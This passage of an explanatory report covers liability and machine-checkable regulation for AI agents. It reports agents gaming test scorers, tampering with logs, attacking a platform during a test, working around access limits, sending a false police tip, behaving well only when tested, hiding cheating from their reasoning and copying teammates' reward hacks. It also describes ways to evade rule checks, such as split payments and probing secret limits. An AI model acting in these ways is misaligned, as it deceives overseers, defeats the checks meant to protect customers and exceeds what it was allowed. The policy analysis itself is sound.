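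This test suits machine checking because it needs only counts of sales and injuries. But a low average injury rate doesn't excuse an obvious mistake, so the test seems more useful for deciding which agents to investigate than for deciding whether a particular customer gets compensation.

### Safe harbours

Companies may find it unfair to pass every official check and still have to pay damages. A safe harbour is a law that protects a company from liability if it took specified precautions. The strongest version O'Keefe and Frazier consider would treat proper use of an approved compliance tool as conclusive proof of reasonable care, which would prevent negligence suits altogether.

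The main argument for a safe harbour is certainty. A company that can't predict what a court will consider reasonable may spend too much on lawyers or keep a useful agent off the market. A safe harbour would also encourage companies to install monitors and vendors to build better ones. Small companies would probably gain the most because they can't afford their own legal analysis.

Approved checks might also help insurers. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues point out that when companies are insured, liability makes them more careful only if insurers price the risk accurately or help reduce it. Insurance doesn't seem to have improved cybersecurity much. An approved check would at least give insurers a specific requirement to set, although they would still need data showing that the check prevents injuries.

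The main argument against a safe harbour is that it removes much of the reason to do more than the check requires. Suppose the provider notices that its agent ignores reactions between creams and medicines. Fixing this costs money, and under the strong version the provider is safe from negligence suits either way. The required level of care also stays the same until the regulator updates the check, and companies that already pass have a reason to oppose any update.

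For physical injuries, this objection seems enough to reject the strong version, which makes the injured customer bear the cost of gaps in the rules. A weaker version could protect companies from fines but not from compensation claims, or it could presume that a company took reasonable care and let the customer rebut this. The protection could also expire every two years unless the regulator reviews the check.

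The European Union's directive bars national law from limiting or excluding a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, so member countries couldn't use the strong version to block claims under it. Member countries could still offer protection from fines or from ordinary negligence claims.

### Treating the agent's acts as its principal's

Negligence and product liability mostly don't depend on anyone's intentions, but many other laws do. For example, fraud usually requires an intention to deceive. If a shop's agent misleads a customer without anyone at the shop knowing, the shop might argue that nobody intended to deceive.

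Ayres and Balkin want to close this gap by treating AI programs as risky agents that lack intentions and work for human principals. Where the law requires intent, it would presume the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and companies behind it would have to meet an objective standard, such as reasonable care, regardless of what they knew.

Principals would be liable in three ways: for what the agent does on their behalf, for carelessly designing, training or supervising it, and for hosting a program for others that creates foreseeable risks. In the allergy case, the first would mainly apply to the shop, the second to both companies, and the third to the provider.

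Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers a person's actual state of mind mainly to protect human liberty. For example, people might avoid criticising politicians if any false statement could make them liable. Current AI programs have no such liberty to protect. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, similarly conclude that attributing an agent's conduct to people or companies achieves the practical aims of legal personhood for AI without its moral implications.

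One objection is that an agent can behave much worse than its principal. If a shop tells its agent to reduce refunds and the agent starts forging delivery records, it seems fair to make the shop compensate customers, but much less fair to convict the owner of fraud.

It can also be hard to identify the right principal. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that companies and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable person behind it. Even when everyone is known, several organisations may share control, which Gardhouse and colleagues call the many-hands problem. Britain's law on self-driving cars partly avoids this problem by making one authorised entity responsible for each car.

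Liability also comes only after the harm, and only if someone detects the harm, proves its cause and finds a defendant who can pay.

### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* proposes that the law treat an agent as a "legal actor", which has legal duties of its own and can break them but doesn't need rights. Developers and users would have to make sure their agents are designed to refuse illegal actions, even ones their principals order.

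The article contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would harm their principals. A henchman is like a drug smuggler who carefully obeys traffic laws to avoid attention. If only the shop is liable, a henchman might sell a dangerous cream whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected compensation.

Under this approach, the agent would reason about laws in ordinary language, whereas most machine-checkable regulation needs someone to code each law. That could help when no coded rule covers the danger. An agent trying to meet the general duty of care might notice the customer's medicine and refuse the sale, or ask a pharmacist.

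The article presents law-following AI as a complement to liability. It calls for proof of law-following before deployment mainly for agents that exercise government power, and leaves open what to require of private businesses. So an agent that sells skin creams might never need such proof.

There are several objections:

- **Nobody can yet guarantee it.** Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent obeys the law during tests and breaks it once oversight weakens.
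- **Obeying the law requires interpretation.** An agent that follows only the wording may defeat the law's purpose. Hernandez Delgado argues that following the purpose requires the same contested moral judgements that law-following was meant to avoid.
- **Perfect obedience could be harmful.** O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues note that lawmakers may never have intended some rarely enforced rules to apply every time.
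- **The agent has no money.** Hernandez Delgado suggests copying Spanish investment funds, which aren't legal persons but can be sued and fined using their own separate assets. But if a company could put €10,000 in such a fund and owe nothing more, it would have bought very cheap protection from its victims.

Critics also worry that companies will blame their agents for harm. The article responds that duties on an agent don't replace the duties of its developers and users, who would have to ensure that it follows the law. The agent's duties would therefore determine what it must refuse to do, and the shop or provider would still pay the customer if the agent failed.

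## How a checked rule can be gamed

A company can pass a check while doing what the rule exists to prevent. In the early 1990s Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan, who studied how British companies handled accounting law, called this creative compliance. For example, a company had to include its subsidiaries' debts in its accounts, so accountants designed companies that it controlled but that fell just outside the legal definition of a subsidiary. The controlling company could then leave their debts out of its accounts without breaking a rule.

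A shop that must not send marketing email without consent could game the check in four ways:

- It can redesign its conduct to fall just outside the rule, for instance by putting offers into delivery updates, which need no consent.
- It can behave well only when somebody is testing it.
- It can feed the check false data, such as consents that customers never gave.
- Its agent can find a loophole that nobody asked it to find. A shop that tells its agent to sell more may not know that the agent has started adding offers to refund confirmations.

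### The economics of rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of deciding what a law requires before people act and after. A rule costs more to write because the lawmaker has to work out the details in advance, but a standard costs more to use because people have to guess what it requires and a court has to decide each case. A rule is therefore the better choice when the same kind of decision comes up often.

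Suppose a payment rule costs £2 million to write and a penny per decision to apply, while a standard costs £200,000 to write and £50 per decision to apply. The rule becomes cheaper overall after about 36,000 decisions. An agent that makes 1,000 payments a day reaches that number in just over five weeks. Recovering the extra cost this quickly is a large part of the case for machine-checkable rules.

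This calculation leaves out gaming. Nobody can design a payment to fall £500 short of a standard, because the standard has no figure until a court applies it. But a rule doesn't have to be crude. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) treats a law's level of detail as separate from when the law gets its content. If a rule misses harmful conduct, the lawmaker can add detail, and a program can easily apply a very detailed rule. How well this works depends on how each added detail affects honest people.

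### Eleven payments of £9,500

Suppose a person must approve any payment above £10,000. A company's agent has to pay a supplier £104,500, and the supplier offers a discount for payment within the hour. The agent makes eleven payments of £9,500. In the temporal logic used for traffic rules, where G means "always" and O means "once", the rule is:

```
G( pay(p) and amount(p) > 10,000 → O(approved(p)) )
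```

All eleven payments satisfy it, because none of them is above £10,000.

The obvious repair is to add up what each recipient has received in the last 30 days, including the new payment:

```
G( pay(p) and total_30_days(recipient(p)) > 10,000 → O(approved(p)) )
```

Now the first £9,500 goes through, but the second takes the total to £19,000 and has to wait for a person. The supplier can get around this by providing eleven accounts in the names of eleven companies it owns. Or the paying company can use eleven agents, if each agent's monitor keeps its own total. The rule can be repaired further, but each repair also holds up more honest payments.

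| What the rule counts | How to get around it | Honest payments it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Each payment | Eleven payments of £9,500 | A single invoice for £12,000 |
| 30-day total per recipient | Eleven recipients with one owner | Weekly payments of £2,400 to a food supplier, from the fifth week on |
| 30-day total per owner | Eleven agents with separate totals | £6,000 each to two hotels in the same chain |
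| The same total across all the company's agents | Agents at a second company | Twelve departments that each buy £900 of stationery from one shop |
| 30-day total for all new recipients | Small early payments, so that a recipient no longer counts as new | £600 each to 20 new freelancers |

The repairs also need more data. The program can read an amount from the payment, but it needs a reliable register to identify a company's owner. And a manager who has to approve the food supplier every week will probably stop reading the requests, and will then be more likely to approve a bad payment.

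Besanson calls one version of this problem constraint laundering, in which an agent escapes a limit by handing the task to another agent. He proposes that the second agent inherit the first one's limits and have only the authority that both share. If one agent may pay £10,000 and the other £50,000, the second can pay only £10,000 when it acts for the first. That prevents a single large payment, but eleven agents with inherited limits can still make eleven payments unless they share a running total. A company could keep that total for its own agents, but unrelated companies would need a bank or other central body to keep a shared one.

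### Volkswagen

American regulators test a car's exhaust on rollers in a laboratory, while a driver follows a published schedule that sets the speed for every second. The steering wheel stays still throughout. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the US with software that detected these tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the time the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, which reduced wear on the exhaust filter and, in some models, the use of cleaning fluid.

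In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. The group expected to show that American diesels were cleaner than European ones, not to find fraud. The legal limit for nitrogen oxides was about 0.043 grams per kilometre. Depending on the route, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times as much and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times as much, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when California's regulator tested them on rollers.

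Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars in December 2014 for a software update. It later admitted in court that updates from this period had also made the software better at using the steering wheel's position to recognise a test. California tested the recalled cars and found that they still emitted far too much on the road. Regulators then refused to approve the 2016 models without an explanation, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating to them in September 2015. The US Environmental Protection Agency put the highest emissions at 40 times the limit. The software was in about 480,000 cars in the US and 11 million worldwide. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, on top of much larger sums to compensate owners and buy back cars.

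The laboratory equipment worked correctly. A more accurate sensor or a tamper-proof test log would have recorded the same pass, because the car was clean while it was on the rollers.

An inspector who poses as a customer faces the same problem. In the mid-2010s Uber used a tool called Greyball to identify officials who were trying to catch its drivers, and showed them a version of the app in which they couldn't get a car. A shop could similarly send suspected inspectors to a more cautious agent. An AI model may also detect the test without anyone writing software to do so, because the customer has no order history and an obviously invented name. To guard against this, *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) put its test inside an ordinary-looking office chat so that the models would be less likely to recognise it.

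### False data

Some checks are easy to fool with a single record. For example, the rule from Kekatos and colleagues that flags payments to unfamiliar recipients relies on the customer's account records. An attacker could make their account count as familiar by first sending the customer £1. The rule treats any account in the records as one the customer has chosen to deal with, but anyone who can send the customer money can create a record.

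Deployers can also falsify their records or leave actions out of them, so it is safer to check compliance against facts they don't control, such as the customer's own confirmation by email.

### AI that looks for loopholes

Finding a gap in a tax code used to take an expensive specialist. Software can now do part of the work by searching a version of the law written as code or by reading the legal text.

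Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, coded a small set of tax and company laws and let a program plan the structure of an imaginary multinational. The program could add subsidiaries, license a patent to them or transfer the patent. Each country had a fixed revenue, so all the plans that operated in every country earned the same amount before tax. Their after-tax profits fell into distinct levels, though they should have been roughly equal. The most profitable plans relied unusually often on two provisions of Dutch tax law, which together made up a real avoidance scheme, the Dutch sandwich. The researchers knew about this scheme when they chose which laws to code, so the result shows that the method can recover a known loophole, but not yet that it can find new ones.

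Language models have found at least one tax scheme that seems to be new. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested two models on 36 known American tax schemes, giving them the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, but not the scheme. A tax lawyer judged 11 of the 36 answers from OpenAI's o1-preview fully workable, and 7 of the 36 from Claude 3.5. The researchers could find no precedent for one of o1-preview's schemes, which used a shared investment fund to give one taxpayer most of a loss and the other investors most of the matching gain.

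Those models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do much better, but the newer models in the study still accepted too many schemes that don't work. When the researchers changed one step so that a scheme could not work, Claude 4 still labeled 20 of the 36 viable. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) similarly reports that GPT-4o struggled to find a known inconsistency in the tax code without an expert's guidance, and concludes that reliable detection needs formal logic tools. Unreliable detection is a bigger problem for a tax authority, which has to investigate every false lead, than for someone looking for a scheme to use, who needs only one that works.

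In both tax studies, the researchers were looking for ways to pay less tax. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether a model finds loopholes when nobody asks for them. They took 32 real sets of rules, on matters such as drug patents and airline tickets, and removed the amendments that had later closed known loopholes. They then trained a mid-sized open model to get a high score in a simulation of each set. The prompt contained the rules and the scoring system but did not mention loopholes. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, the researchers patched the rules and continued.

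The model found loopholes matching 61% of the removed amendments. Training was responsible for less of this than the headline suggests, since sampling many answers from the untrained model found 54%. Many of these loopholes are also publicly documented, so the model may have read about them. The behaviour under pressure is more informative:

- Making the penalties in the score up to 20 times heavier delayed the first loophole, but the model still found most of them.
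- Later strategies often kept the same underlying trick and changed only enough to fit the wording of the patch.
- The model often refused when someone asked it outright to find loopholes, but almost never when the task was to maximise a score.
- When the model reviewed its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes.

Everything happened in a simulation run by another language model, so these figures don't show how often a deployed agent would do this. But they suggest that telling an agent to maximise sales within the rules partly amounts to telling it to look for gaps in those rules.

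### What agents did in 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models took actions they should not have during the company's tests and internal work. In some, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. In others, it got around the limits of its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

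A list of prohibitions can have gaps. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a model that was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. The model sent a police department an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Nothing suggests it was trying to exploit the gap, but a program checking those instructions might well have passed the action anyway. A standard such as "don't deceive anyone" would have covered it.

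In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an evaluation group, investigated with Redwood Research. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents' apparent motive was to understand how the test's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, that they then worked together for days on getting the scorer to accept cheats, and that some tried to tamper with logs. METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze. This is strong evidence that capable agents may study the check itself, at least when a score depends on it.

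Cheating can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions prohibited. They could also report the fault. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each member's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

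Correcting the record afterwards prevented only some of the copying. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat, compared with 96% when it didn't. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but a third of the agents who saw the rejected code cheated anyway, probably because it showed them a method that worked. Warnings from honest teammates were more effective. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two warnings.

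These experiments covered one kind of task, and most used one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Still, if a payment monitor wrongly approves a split payment, other agents that can read the approval log may learn to do the same. A company should probably keep agents from reading approved violations and remove those entries after an audit instead of just relabelling them.

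### Purpose clauses and anti-avoidance rules

A lawmaker could amend the payment rule to prohibit arranging payments mainly to avoid approval. This would cover the eleven payments, the eleven recipients and the eleven agents without listing them. Tax law has similar provisions, such as the general anti-abuse rule the UK has had since 2013, which lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of an arrangement that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action.

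However, the clause is a standard, so a person has to apply it. In Kaplow's terms, the cost of this review is acceptable if it is needed only rarely, for instance when the program flags many payments just under £10,000.

Honest companies lose some certainty because they can no longer rely on the number alone. They tend to ask for guidance on what counts as avoidance, and McBarnet and Whelan warned that detailed guidance can turn a broad principle back into rules that people can plan around. The thesis *Reconceptualising corporate compliance* challenges what it calls a powerful perception that creative compliance is a legitimate corporate strategy. Managers who hold that view will probably treat a purpose clause as one more risk to weigh.

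### Varied tests and outcome checks

After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU began requiring emissions tests on public roads for new models in 2017. Traffic, hills and weather differ on every trip, so software can't recognize the test by matching the drive to a fixed schedule. The road tests were less precise, and at first the EU allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on them. A regulator testing agents could likewise vary the customers, amounts and timing, and base its test cases on real past conversations. But a deployer who fails a test that can't be repeated can more easily dispute the result, so the regulator needs to keep a full record of how it ran the test.

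Another approach is to measure the result the rule is meant to protect. For payments, an auditor could compare the total that left the company with the total managers approved, however many payments, recipients and agents were involved. Liu and colleagues also recommend monitoring outcomes, because individually allowed steps can become harmful when an agent combines them.

Outcome checks happen later than a block on the payment, and the same numbers can have innocent causes. Companies can also game the measure. If the regulator counts complaints about marketing email, a shop can lower the count by making it harder to complain.

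### Random audits and penalties

Random audits have a useful property against splitting. Suppose an auditor examines 5% of all payments. A single payment of £104,500 has a 5% chance of selection. The chance that the auditor selects at least one of eleven payments is

1 − 0.95¹¹ = 43%

At a 10% audit rate, the chance of detection is 69%. Splitting therefore makes detection more likely, provided the auditor also looks at the recipient's other payments, because a single payment of £9,500 looks normal.

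Okamoto and colleagues found that telling an agent about weak enforcement can reduce its compliance. They had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant under a rule that purchases over $1,000 must go to suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the researchers presented the rule as a requirement and mentioned no penalty, nearly every model complied almost every time. When the researchers added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4. Several other models didn't change. The fine equals the saving from using the uncertified supplier, so breaking the rule looks profitable unless an audit is certain.

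News of real enforcement had the opposite effect and raised compliance. Under a more neutrally worded rule with the same weak penalty, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time without such news and 92% of the time when told that another company had been fined. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so small differences mean little, but these differences are large. Companies should probably leave the odds of an audit out of an agent's instructions, and regulators should publicise the fines they impose.

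Some laws punish the intent to evade a rule. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and since 1986 it has been a crime to split a deposit to avoid the report, even if each smaller deposit would be legal on its own. But the law also led to seizures from small businesses that had earned their cash lawfully, and in 2019 Congress restricted the IRS's power to seize money on this basis.

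Intent is harder to establish when an agent split the payments. Its written reasoning may help, since in 96% of the violations that Okamoto and colleagues examined, the agent's reasoning mentioned the rule it was breaking. However, Vaid cites research in which developers penalised a model for reasoning that revealed cheating, and the model learned to cheat while hiding its intention. It is simpler to penalise a company that knew its agent was splitting payments or ignored obvious signs of it.

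### Whether to publish the check

A rule needs to be published so that the people who must obey it know what it is and the people it protects can challenge a bad interpretation. Publication also lets outsiders look for gaps. Fratrič and colleagues want AI tools to help citizens, and not only well-advised companies, do this with tax law. A regulator could run the same search on a draft rule before it takes effect.

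The argument against publishing a rule's code is that evaders can read it too, and AI makes it easier for them to search for loopholes. Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software depended on knowing the test schedule. Because of this risk, Blair-Stanek and colleagues published only five of their 36 tax schemes, including the one that appeared to be new, but gave all 36 to the US tax authority.

Secrecy protects a simple check much less than it seems to, because every refusal reveals something about the rule. Suppose a company knows only that a secret payment limit is a multiple of £100 and no higher than £100,000. The company can find the exact limit with ten test payments by halving the range each time, and an agent can make those attempts in seconds. To prevent this, the monitor would have to count blocked attempts and bring in a person after a few, which is a good idea even when the limit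 is public.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the rule, its code and its test cases, but keep secret which payments the auditor will select, when inspectors will pose as customers and which patterns trigger an investigation. The US tax authority already does roughly this, applying a public tax code but keeping secret the formula that helps it select returns for audit.

A newly discovered loophole in official code could be handled like a software flaw, which security researchers usually report privately and publish after a deadline, so that the developer has time to fix it. But a gap in the legislation itself may take years to close. Meanwhile, the people who already know about it can keep using it, and a regulator may be tempted to keep quiet about its own mistake. The deadline should therefore apply even if the repair isn't ready, perhaps with an extension when publication would put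 people in physical danger.
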